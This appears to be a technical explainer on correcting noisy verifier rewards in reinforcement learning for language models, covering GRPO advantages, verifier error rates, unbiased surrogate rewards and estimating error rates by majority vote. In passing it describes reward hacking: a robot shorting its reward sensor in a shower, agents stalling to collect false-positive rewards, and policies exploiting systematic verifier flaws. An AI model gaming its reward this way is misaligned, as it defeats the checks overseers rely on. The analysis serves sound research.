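# Correcting noisy rewards in reinforcement learning from verifiers

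## How verifiers reward a model and how they err

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring its actions, and making high-scoring actions more likely. The part that chooses the actions is called the policy, and the score is called the reward. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and its answer is sampled from those probabilities. For a maths problem, the reward might be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program usually does the scoring, and it can make mistakes. Correcting noisy rewards means adjusting the training signal for these mistakes, using known or estimated rates at which the program accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones.

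### From a reward to an update

The trainer wants to raise the average reward of the answers the policy produces, so it needs to know which small change to the model's parameters would do that. Nobody can compute this by going through every possible answer. The policy gradient gets around the problem with an identity that needs only samples:

∇E[R(y)] = E[(R(y) − b) · ∇log π(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is a sampled answer, R(y) is its reward, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to y. The gradient ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. Training samples an answer and moves the parameters in this direction, scaling the step by R(y) − b, where b is a number called the baseline. Any b that does not depend on the answer leaves the average step unchanged and can make individual steps vary less (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO,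 and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). The baseline is usually the average reward, so the update makes better-than-average answers more probable and worse ones less probable.

For language models, the reward used to come mostly from a second model that had learned to imitate human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models after pretraining, kept that setup but put a verification function in the reward model's place, and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The verification function, or verifier, compares a final answer with an answer key, say, or runs a program against tests. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one iteration into four steps:

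1. The policy samples G answers to the same prompt. Each answer is a rollout, and the G rollouts together are a group.
2. The verifier scores each rollout, usually with 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected.
3. The trainer turns each score into an advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than its group's average.
4. A policy-gradient step makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and rollouts with negative advantages less likely.

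Most of the variation between methods lies in the third step. Write r̃ᵢ for the score of rollout i, m for the mean score of the group and d for its standard deviation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses

Aᵢ = (r̃ᵢ − m) / d

and Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed as a repair, drops the division:

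Aᵢ = r̃ᵢ − m

(Dr. GRPO also drops a division by answer length, which had made long wrong answers cheaper than short ones.)

Take a group of four with scores 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5, every score lies 0.5 away from it, and so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well. GRPO gives advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1, and Dr. GRPO gives +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5. (Code that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G gives ±0.87 for GRPO.)

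That factor of two changes with the group. For scores of 1, 0, 0, 0, the standard deviation is 0.43, and GRPO gives +1.73 to the success and −0.58 to each failure, against +0.75 and −0.25 under Dr. GRPO. With a single success among 64 rollouts, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies every advantage by about eight. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero under either formula, and the policy learns nothing from the group. Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick put their share at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates.

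Training objectives often also include clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping limits how much the objective can gain from a large change in an answer's probability during one round of updates. The KL penalty subtracts β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, while Liu and colleagues set it to zero. They argued that the penalty is meant to keep the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based verifier is accurate everywhere. This argument holds only if the verifier remains correct on whatever answers the policy learns to produce.

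### True and observed reward

The true reward, r, is what a perfect verifier would give. The observed reward, r̃, is what the actual verifier gives, and it is the only one that training can use. The true reward depends on what the designer counts as correct. Most work considers only the final answer. If a designer also wants valid reasoning, then a verifier errs when it accepts a right answer reached through faulty steps, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies.

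With rewards of 0 and 1 there are two ways to go wrong, each with its own rate:

- The false-positive rate, ρ0, is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer: ρ0 = P(r̃ = 1 | r = 0).
- The false-negative rate, ρ1, is the probability that it rejects a correct one: ρ1 = P(r̃ = 0 | r = 1).

The confusion matrix C holds both. Each row is a true reward and each column an observed one:

| | Observed 0 | Observed 1 |
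|---|---|---|
| True 0 | 1 − ρ0 | ρ0 |
| True 1 | ρ1 | 1 − ρ1 |

Wang, Liu and Li (2018) described reward noise this way before RLVR, in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*. They allowed any finite number of reward levels and used a matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the probability that true level j is observed as level k. The noise they had in mind came from robot sensors that misread in poor light, human instructors who disagree, and attackers who tamper with the signal.

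One number summarises the two-level case, Youden's index:

J = 1 − ρ0 − ρ1

J is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one, and it equals the determinant of C. A perfect verifier has J = 1. When J = 0, the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. When J is negative, it accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. Given the true reward r, the average observed reward is ρ0 + J·r. If ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, wrong answers receive an average reward of 0.1 and correct ones 0.8, so J = 0.7.

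Both rates are conditional on whether the answer is correct, so they are easy to confuse with rates that are conditional on the verifier's verdict. Suppose ρ0 = 0.05, ρ1 = 0.10, and the policy answers the prompt correctly with probability s = 0.3. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier rejects 30 of the 300 correct ones and 665 of the 700 wrong ones, so about 4% of its rejections are mistakes. If the policy improves to s = 0.7 and the verifier stays the same, 70 of its 355 rejections are mistakes, or about 20%. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. That figure is the share of rejections that were mistakes, so it can't be used as ρ1 in a formula.

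A verifier's error on one rollout also changes the advantages of the others in its group. If the verifier was wrong to accept the last answer in the earlier group with scores 1, 0, 0, 1, the true rewards were 1, 0, 0, 0. Under GRPO, that answer received an advantage of +1 when it should have received −0.58. The false positive also changed the mean and standard deviation that all four answers share, which lowered the correct answer's advantage from +1.73 to +1 and those of the two correctly rejected answers from −0.58 to −1.

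### Where the errors come from

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the stock example of a false negative, in which the answer key has 1/3, the model writes 12/36, and a checker with brittle rules for equivalence marks it wrong. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives others, such as 0.5π against 90° and "3 hours" against "180 minutes". Huang, Zeng and colleagues ran three popular rule-based checkers on answers to problems from four maths datasets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct answers, and they rejected more when a stronger model had written the answers.

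Much of this has little to do with mathematics. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote answer keys in ways that preserve their meaning and fed the results to four checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The default configuration of one widely used library never rejected an unreduced fraction like 12/36, yet it rejected 37.2% of the variants that differed only in whitespace or punctuation, such as a full stop at the end. (These figures are not estimates of ρ1 either, since real models do not produce each kind of variant equally often.)

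Unit tests tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. One task in the HumanEval benchmark asks for a function that returns the common elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows a ChatGPT solution that sorts the elements and then converts them to a set, which loses the order. The program passed every test in the benchmark but failed an added test in which both lists were 6, 8, 1. Larger test suites also miss errors. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), an off-the-shelf coding agent found 589 faulty programs among 20,375 that official suites had accepted. This rate of about 3% is a lower bound, because pooling the findings of five agents raised the count to 906.

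*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examines a case more relevant to training. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version adds about 105. Of the samples from an untrained model that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the added ones (a share of accepted programs, so not ρ0). The added tests serve as a second verifier, which also errs, so a program that fails them isn't necessarily wrong. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that earned reward during the main model's training but failed the added tests, and found genuine bugs in 47.6%. The rest failed for reasons such as faulty added tests, inputs outside the task's stated limits, or timeouts.

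The third common kind of verifier is another language model, prompted or trained to judge whether an answer is right. It can recognise that 180 minutes is 3 hours, but superficial cues can mislead it. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response that was just a colon. Their survey also reports error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers (ρ0 = 0) and rejected about a tenth of the right ones (ρ1 = 0.104), so J ≈ 0.90. A language-model verifier accepted about a third of the wrong answers (ρ0 = 0.336) and rejected about 16% of the right ones (ρ1 = 0.162), so J ≈ 0.50.

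Still, a verifier's type does not determine whether it mostly accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) calibrated the reward model AceMath-7B-RM on partly synthetic data. The model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its J of about 0.59 is not far from the language-model verifier's 0.50, but its mix of errors is nearly the opposite.

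### Random and systematic error

Two rates fully describe a verifier only if its errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a random error as one that does not depend on the prompt or the answer once the true reward is fixed. A flaky test, which occasionally fails a correct program, comes close. *AuraForge* (2026), an audit of security tests for coding agents, reports flaky runs among the causes of wrong verdicts. A systematic error depends on features of the prompt or the answer. For example, one checker that Xin tested compares numbers with a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000, so it always rejects 9,001 when the key is 9,000 but accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000. The errors involving the unreduced fraction, the unsorted list and the colon are also systematic. A policy cannot influence random errors, but it can learn to produce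 or avoid the features that cause systematic ones, so ρ0 and ρ1 can shift during training. The basic correction formulas assume random errors.

Training on a fallible verifier therefore raises three questions. The first is how to correct the reward, usually by building a surrogate reward, a value computed from the observed reward that equals the true one on average. The second is which errors distort the learned policy most, since two verifiers with the same J can err in opposite directions. The third, which needs experiments to answer, is whether a correction that is right in theory still works for a language model, since it must pass through group means, standard deviations, clipping and perhaps a KL penalty before it changes the model.

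## Building an unbiased reward when the error rates are known

Any correction requires an assumption about how the verifier errs. Without one, the same high observed rewards could come from a policy that does well or from one that does badly under a verifier whose judgments are all reversed. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) formalized and proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*.

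In this model, an agent moves between states for t steps and collects a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A corruption function, unknown to the agent, converts the true reward of each state into the observed one. The agent's regret is the total true reward that the best policy for that environment would have collected, minus the total true reward the agent collected. If every assignment of true rewards and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any agent could have.

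The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. In the mirror image, a state whose true reward was r has true reward 1 − r, and the corruption function is changed so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it acts identically in both. If it collects a true total of G over t steps in one, it collects t − G in the other. In the environment where the best policy's total, M, exceeds the worst policy's total, m, by the widest margin, the agent's regret is M − G. In the mirror image, the best possible total is t − m, so the regret is (t − m) − (t − G), or G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2.

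In their example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum. The robot does badly by staying in the shower if the shower reward is false, and by baking cakes instead if the cake reward is false. It cannot tell from its observations which of the two is false.

Everitt and colleagues also showed that an agent can still do badly when only a few states are corrupt, high rewards are plentiful, and the agent can go to any state and stay there. They constructed cases with n possibly corrupt states in which an agent that maximises observed reward loses, in the long run, 1 − 1/n per step (0.9 out of a possible 1, for ten states). An agent that knows about the corruption and maximises its best estimate of the true reward does just as badly. Both fail because the agent sees a state's reward only while it is in that state, so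 it has no other evidence to contradict a false reading. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can work out the true rewards when it can see each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, it takes a majority vote.

The confusion matrix is a different kind of assumption. In the model above, the state determines the error, so errors are systematic and a second visit gives the same wrong reading. Wang and colleagues assumed random errors, whose average is predictable. The mirror image swaps right and wrong answers, so a verifier that accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones becomes one that accepts 10% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, and J goes from 0.6 to −0.6. A designer who knows that J is positive can therefore rule out the mirror image. A designer who knows both error rates can also recover the true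 average reward exactly.

### Solving for the surrogate

The construction comes from supervised classification. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) considered training data in which labels flip with known probabilities that depend on the true label. They replaced the loss on each example with a weighted combination of the losses for the observed label and the opposite label. They chose the weights so that this combination, averaged over possible flips, equals the loss for the true label. Wang and colleagues applied the same correction to rewards, and El Mansouri and colleagues later used the binary version to train language models.

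For rewards of 0 and 1 the derivation takes a few lines. Let a be the value that training will use when the verifier accepts an answer, and b the value when it rejects one. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ0 and a correct one with probability 1 − ρ1, so the averages come out right if

ρ0·a + (1 − ρ0)·b = 0

(1 − ρ1)·a + ρ1·b = 1

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)(a − b) = 1, and so a − b = 1/J. The first equation rearranges to b = −ρ0·(a − b). Hence

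a = (1 − ρ0)/J and b = −ρ0/J

One formula covers both cases, where r̂ is the surrogate reward:

r̂ = (r̃ − ρ0)/J

Subtracting ρ0 removes what a wrong answer earns on average, and dividing by J stretches the gap between correct and wrong answers back to 1. (For a verifier that returns +1 and −1, convert to 1 and 0, apply the formula, and convert back.)

If a verifier has ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.3, then J = 0.6. The corrected reward is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for an observed 1 and −0.1/0.6 ≈ −0.167 for an observed 0.

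| | Chance of acceptance | Average observed reward | Average surrogate reward | Variance of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.167 = 0 | 0.25 |
| Correct answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.167 = 1 | 0.58 |

The variances are ρ0(1 − ρ0)/J² for wrong answers and ρ1(1 − ρ1)/J² for correct ones. With a perfect verifier both would be zero.

The same arithmetic works for a batch. Suppose the policy writes 1,000 answers, of which 300 are correct. On average, the verifier accepts 210 of the correct answers and 70 of the wrong ones, 280 in all, and rejects the other 720. The surrogate rewards sum to 280 × 1.5 − 720 × 0.167 ≈ 300, the true number of correct answers, even though a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong.

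The surrogate doesn't correct individual verdicts. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts receives 1.5 instead of 1, and a correct answer that it rejects receives slightly less than zero. For a single answer, the surrogate is usually a worse estimate of the true reward than the raw verdict. In the example, the mean squared error on correct answers rises from 0.30 to 0.58.

The surrogate reward still helps because the average policy gradient update depends only on the average reward for each answer. Each update multiplies a reward by ∇log π(y | x), which does not depend on the verifier's verdict. Replacing the true reward with a noisy one that has the same average for every answer therefore leaves the average update unchanged. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives this result for REINFORCE, the classical form of the policy gradient, when independent noise with mean zero is added to each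 reward. The variance of the surrogate's noise depends on whether the answer is correct, but its mean is still zero, so the same argument applies as long as the update is linear in the reward. GRPO's update is not linear because it divides by the group's standard deviation, so unbiased rewards don't guarantee an unbiased GRPO update.

The designer's estimates of the two rates will be somewhat off. Suppose the true rates are 0.1 and 0.3 but the designer uses 0.05 and 0.2, and so divides by 0.75 instead of 0.6. Wrong answers then receive an average reward of 0.07 and correct ones 0.87, a gap of 0.8 instead of 1. In general, the gap is the true J divided by the estimated J. Subtracting a baseline removes the remaining offset, so for a policy that makes one decision per prompt, moderately wrong estimates change only the effective step size. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a guarantee of policy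 improvement in which the estimation error appears as the same ratio.

### Rewards with more than two levels

Some verifiers give partial credit. Number the reward levels from 0 to M − 1, and let R_j be the reward at level j. The designer now needs M surrogate values, one for each level that the verifier might report, and unbiasedness gives M equations. For every true level j,

C_j0·R̂_0 + C_j1·R̂_1 + … + C_j,M−1·R̂_M−1 = R_j

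Here R̂_k is the surrogate for a reported level k, and the C_jk are the entries of the confusion matrix. In matrix form this is C·R̂ = R, and Wang and colleagues solve it by inverting the matrix:

R̂ = C⁻¹·R

The binary formula is the case M = 2. C has an inverse only if no row is a weighted sum of the other rows. For instance, if the verifier's reports have the same probabilities under two different true levels, neither the reports nor any surrogate can separate those levels.

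Suppose a grader for programs gives 0 for a failure, 1 for a partial solution and 2 for a complete one. Complete solutions take longer to run, and the grader times out on 60% of them and reports 0.

| | Observed 0 | Observed 1 | Observed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| True 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The first two rows leave rewards of 0 and 1 unchanged. The third requires 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × R̂_2 = 2, so an observed 2 becomes 5. This increase compensates for the 60% of complete solutions that time out and receive 0.

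For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat each interval as a level. Narrower intervals lose less detail but make the confusion matrix larger and harder to estimate. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) lists this among the method's limitations. The method also requires a known, finite set of reward values, and because it handles the matrix separately, it can't use the fact that similar actions in similar states tend to earn similar rewards.

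### When the correction changes the best policy

An unbiased reward helps only if training on the biased one would produce a different policy or take longer to reach the same one. In the most common kind of RLVR, both rewards lead to the same policy.

Suppose the policy makes one decision, the verifier scores it once with 0 or 1, and both error rates are constant. The average observed reward is ρ0 + J·r. If J is positive, correct answers still receive a higher reward on average than wrong ones, so the policy that maximises the observed reward also maximises the true one. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, works through the symmetric case, where both rates equal ε. The average is then (1 − 2ε)·r + ε, so the noise shrinks the gradient without moving the optimum.

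The correction also leaves the direction of each average update unchanged. As Gupta and Joshi note, subtracting the group mean removes ρ0, and what remains is the true signal multiplied by J. Dividing by J restores the signal's size, but multiplying the learning rate by 1/J, or about 1.7 when J = 0.6, would have the same effect. This holds even if J varies between prompts, provided the learning rate can vary with it, because each answer is compared only with other answers to the same prompt. Without the correction, a single learning rate gives less weight to prompts on which the verifier is less reliable.

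Chen and colleagues state a more general condition. The best policy does not change if the noise only multiplies the average reward by a positive constant and adds another constant (a positive affine change), but a general confusion matrix may change it. With two reward levels, the condition always holds when J is positive, because a straight line passes through any two points. The condition needs some qualification, though, and a policy can be worse off in several ways without a correction.

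In tasks with many steps, the added constant is harmless only if every policy collects it equally often. Suppose an agent earns a true reward of 1 for finishing a task, which ends the episode, and 0 for every step before that. With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.3, finishing earns 0.7 on average, and each earlier step earns an average of 0.1 from false positives. An agent that waits ten steps and then finishes earns an average total of 1.7, and it would earn more by waiting longer.

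Discounting, which multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay, fixes this only if it is strong. Waiting forever is worth 0.1/(1 − γ), which exceeds 0.7 whenever γ is above about 0.86. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, waiting is worth 10. Under the surrogate reward it is worth 0 on average and finishing is worth 1, so the incentive to delay disappears. (Subtracting ρ0 from every reward would be enough here. The division by J only changes the scale.)

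Errors can also make an agent finish too soon. In CartPole, a standard control task, a cart balances a pole and earns +1 for every step until the pole falls, up to 200. In one setting, Wang and colleagues changed the reward to −1 with probability 0.7. Each step then earned −0.4 on average, so the agent did best by dropping the pole quickly. A deep Q-network, which learns the value of each action with a neural network, scored 17.2 on average when trained on the noisy reward and 185.8 when trained on the surrogate with known error rates.

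Neither problem arises when a language model writes one answer and receives one verdict, however many tokens the answer contains, but they could if the model works in stages and receives a noisy reward at each stage.

**More than two levels.** With the grader that times out, a complete solution earns 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average, while a partial solution always earns 1. A policy trained on the observed reward therefore learns to write partial solutions, even though the grader never gives a solution more than its true reward. The surrogate reward brings the average for complete solutions back to 2.

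Noise can also change the ranking of actions even when it keeps the reward levels in the right order. Suppose that true levels 0, 1 and 2 had average observed rewards of 0, 1 and 1.2. An action that reaches level 2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise gets 0 has a true average of 1.2, which is higher than the 1 from an action that always reaches level 1. But its observed average is 0.72, which is lower than the other action's 1. When the outcomes of actions are uncertain, the ranking is guaranteed to be preserved only if the average observed reward is a straight-line function of the true reward.

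**Error rates can depend on the answer** when the errors are in the answer key. Take a yes-or-no question where, given everything the policy could know, the true answer is "yes" with probability 0.6. Suppose the key wrongly records 30% of true yeses as "no" and 10% of true noes as "yes". Answering "yes" then matches the key with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46, and "no" matches it with probability 0.54. A policy that maximises agreement with the key will therefore answer "no", which is wrong with probability 0.6.

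The reason is that the two answers have different error rates. For "yes", ρ0 is 0.1 and ρ1 is 0.3, and for "no" the rates are swapped. J is 0.6 for both, but "no" receives the larger added constant. Natarajan and colleagues derived the general result for classifiers. With these rates, the best classifier on the noisy labels predicts "yes" only when the true probability of "yes" exceeds two thirds, instead of one half. Correcting each answer with its own pair of rates restores the average rewards to 0.6 and 0.4. Using one pair of rates for all answers would leave the preference for "no" in place.

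**A fixed KL penalty.** The penalty is weighed against the reward, so the reward's size matters as well as its ranking. When the objective is average reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β) under the true reward, but only by e^(J/β) under the observed one. If the reference policy succeeds 30% of the time, β is 0.5 and J is 0.6, the best policy's success probability falls from 0.76 to 0.59. More training would not close this gap, but using the surrogate reward or multiplying β by J would. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result for an idealised form of GRPO with β fixed, where noise strictly lowers the success probability at which training settles, even though J is positive.

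How much this matters depends on β. At β = 0.04, the two factors in the plain objective are e^25 and e^15, and either one raises a success probability of 0.3 almost to 1.

### What the correction costs

Wang and colleagues proved three results about learning from the surrogate when the confusion matrix is known. The first concerns Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. After every step, it moves that action's estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the surrogate replaces the reward in this rule, the estimates still converge to the true optimal values with probability 1. The environment must be finite, and the step sizes must have an infinite sum while their squares have a finite sum. The proof uses the fact that the surrogate leaves the target's average unchanged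 and its variance finite.

Convergence in the limit may take a long time. For a version of Q-learning that can query a simulator for any state and action, Wang and colleagues' second result bounds the number of queries needed to get within a chosen distance of the optimum. This bound exceeds the one for clean rewards by a factor that grows as 1/det(C)², which is 1/J² for binary rewards. At the error rates given earlier, the factor is about 1.2 for the rule-based checker, 2.9 for AceMath-7B-RM and 4 for the language-model verifier. El Mansouri and colleagues also used a reward model for code, RM-Mistral-7B, that accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23.3% of correct ones, which gives a J of 0.237 and a factor of about 18. These factors come from a worst-case guarantee for a particular algorithm, so they indicate how the number of queries grows as J shrinks but don't predict how much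 data a language model would need. For classification, Natarajan and colleagues found that the part of their error bound due to limited data grows as 1/J.

The third result bounds the variance of the surrogate, which is at least that of the true reward and at most M²/det(C)² times the square of the largest reward. The upper bound is loose. For rewards of 0 and 1 it is 4/J², while the variance can never exceed 1/(4J²). With many levels the bound can be almost meaningless. For example, with 17 levels, from 0 to 16, and a verifier that is right 90% of the time and otherwise reports one of the other levels at random, the determinant is about 0.17 and the bound is roughly 10,000 times the square of the largest reward. But the surrogate values run only from about −1 to 17, barely more than the original range. With more than two levels, it is better to compute C⁻¹R and look at the values than to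 judge by the determinant.

For binary rewards there is an exact expression. If the policy succeeds with probability s, the variance of the surrogate over its answers is

s(1 − s) + s·ρ1(1 − ρ1)/J² + (1 − s)·ρ0(1 − ρ0)/J²

The first term is the variance that a perfect verifier would give, and the others come from the actual verifier's errors. El Mansouri and colleagues use the same decomposition to recover the first term, subtracting estimates of the error terms from the measured variance. With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.3, the total variance at s = 0.5 is 0.67, which is 2.7 times the 0.25 that a perfect verifier would give. The ratio is 6.6 at s = 0.05 and about 13 at s = 0.95. The relative increase is therefore largest on prompts that the policy almost always fails, where false positives outnumber the few real successes, and on prompts that it almost always solves, where most rejections are mistakes.

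The method breaks down near J = 0. With ρ0 = 0.5 and ρ1 = 0.45, J is 0.05, and the surrogate is +10 for every acceptance and −10 for every rejection. Correct answers still average 1 and wrong ones 0, but only over a huge number of answers. Small errors in the estimated rates also become serious. If the designer overestimates each rate by 0.03, the estimated J is −0.01, and training rewards wrong answers more than correct ones, by five times the intended gap. A reliably negative J is less of a problem, since the formula then correctly reverses the verdicts. Natarajan and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues assume that J is not negative, whereas Wang and colleagues require only that the matrix has an inverse.

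To reduce the variance, Wang and colleagues suggest using a weighted average of the raw and surrogate rewards. The weight η multiplies the raw reward in the paper's text but the surrogate in its pseudocode. If w is the weight on the surrogate, w = 0 gives the raw reward with its bias, and w = 1 gives the unbiased reward with its full variance.

For binary rewards, this compromise helps less than it seems to, because every mixture is the observed reward multiplied by one constant and shifted by another. With J = 0.6 and w = 0.5, the gap in average reward between correct and wrong answers is 0.8, compared with 1 for the surrogate, but the standard deviation of the noise is also 20% smaller. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore the same for every w. When each answer gets one verdict and training subtracts the average reward, changing w has the same effect as changing the learning rate.

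With more reward levels, the mixture can help because it only has to rank the average rewards correctly, not correct each one fully. For the grader that times out, w = 0.5 turns an observed 2 into 3.5. Complete solutions then average 1.4, more than the 1 for a partial solution, and their reward has a variance of 2.9, compared with 6 under the full correction. Any w above one sixth puts complete solutions ahead of partial ones.

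## Estimating the errors from repeated rewards in games and control

The surrogate reward requires the confusion matrix, which a designer seldom has. Wang and colleagues estimated it during training from the noisy rewards alone. They adapted a method from crowdsourcing, in which several people label the same item and the majority answer is treated as correct. An agent in a game often takes the same action in the same state many times. If the true reward is the same each time, any variation in the observed reward must be noise, and the most common observed reward is probably the true one.

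### The majority-vote estimator

The procedure runs alongside ordinary training:

1. Set C to the identity matrix, which treats every observed reward as correct.
2. After each action, add the observed reward to a list for that state and action. Each list has a maximum length, so old rewards drop out.
3. Once the lists hold enough rewards, take the most common reward in each list as the true reward for that state and action. Break ties at random.
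4. Pool all the lists whose majority is level j. The share of their entries at level k is the new estimate of C_jk.
5. Compute the surrogate rewards from the estimated matrix, train on them, and keep collecting.

Suppose an agent has visited six state-action pairs ten times each:

| Pair | Observed 0 | Observed 1 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
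| 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

The first three pairs have a majority of 0, and 3 of their 30 observations differ from it, so the estimate of ρ0 is 0.1. In the other three pairs, 9 of 30 observations differ from the majority, so the estimate of ρ1 is 0.3. With these rates, the surrogate values are again 1.5 and −0.167.

For these six pairs, the agent could simply use the majority as the reward. The matrix helps with pairs the agent has seen only once or twice, because it applies information about the noise from the well-sampled pairs.

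The estimator works only if the true reward for each pair is deterministic. Suppose the verifier is perfect and an action earns a true reward of 1 on 70% of occasions and 0 on the rest. The action's list of rewards will look like that of pair 4, and the estimator will count the correct zeros as false negatives. The surrogate formula also works for random true rewards, as long as the error rates come from another source.

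Estimating error rates by majority vote also needs many observations of each pair. With one observation, the majority always matches it, so the estimated error rates are zero. With three, at most one can disagree with the majority, so no estimate can exceed a third. If both true rates are 0.3 and half the pairs truly earn 1, three observations per pair give an average estimate of only 0.21. The designer would then divide by 0.58 instead of 0.4 when correcting the rewards. At these error rates, the majority is wrong for about 22% of pairs with three observations and about 8% with eleven.

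Finally, at each true level, the correct report must be more common than any single wrong one. The grader that times out on 60% of complete solutions fails this condition, since its majority verdict on a complete solution is 0. The condition can fail even when J is positive. With ρ0 = 0.05 and ρ1 = 0.6, J is 0.35 and the surrogate works if the designer knows the rates, but majority voting marks every correct answer as wrong. If both rates are 0.7, the vote is wrong everywhere, and majority voting estimates both rates as 0.3. The surrogate then gives wrong answers an average of 1 and correct ones an average of 0. This is the mirror image from Everitt and colleagues' proof, and majority voting excludes it only by assuming that correct reports are the most common.

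Most tasks have too many states for exact repeats, so Wang and colleagues merged similar ones. They divided CartPole's observations into 80 cells and kept a list of rewards for each combination of cell and action. With two actions, this makes 160 lists, which would collect about 60 rewards each over 10,000 training steps if the agent visited them evenly. For Pendulum, where the agent swings a pendulum up and keeps it upright, they used 16,000 cells and 150,000 steps, which gives fewer than ten rewards per cell on average.

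For Atari games, where each observation is an image, they treated 32 adjacent frames as one state. They kept the rewards for only the latest 1,000 such states and re-estimated the matrix every 100 steps. Grouping frames this way assumes that adjacent frames have the same true reward. If the player scores on one frame out of 32, the majority reward is 0, so the real point is counted as a false positive.

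Discarding old rewards lets the estimates follow changes in the noise. In a small test environment that rewards reaching one particular state, the researchers changed the error rates three times in 70,000 steps, and the estimator adjusted each time. They also proposed a separate matrix for each state when the noise differs between states, although each matrix would then be estimated from far fewer observations.

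### CartPole and Pendulum

Wang and colleagues added artificial noise to the rewards of two control tasks and seven Atari games. The noise level, which is the probability that the noise process replaces a reward, ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. Some of the noise was symmetric, and some changed different reward values in different ways. Most results come from three random seeds, but the CartPole learning curves come from ten.

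On CartPole they tried five algorithms. These are the average scores, out of a maximum of 200, for training on the uncorrected reward and on the surrogate with estimated rates:

| Algorithm | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.3 | Noise 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 170.0 → 181.9 | 134.9 → 161.1 | 56.6 → 172.1 |
| Cross-entropy method | 98.1 → 99.3 | 28.8 → 82.2 | 19.2 → 83.0 |
| SARSA | 165.2 → 171.5 | 144.4 → 159.6 | 12.6 → 174.4 |
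| Deep Q-network | 187.2 → 200.0 | 173.4 → 186.7 | 17.2 → 189.3 |
| Dueling deep Q-network | 187.8 → 185.6 | 168.6 → 200.0 | 11.8 → 191.3 |

The correction matters most at a noise level of 0.7, where uncorrected rewards favour dropping the pole. At 0.1 and 0.3, the average observed reward is still positive, so keeping the pole up remains the best policy.

CartPole is an easy test in one respect, because every true reward is +1. A designer who knew this could ignore the observed rewards and give the agent +1 per step.

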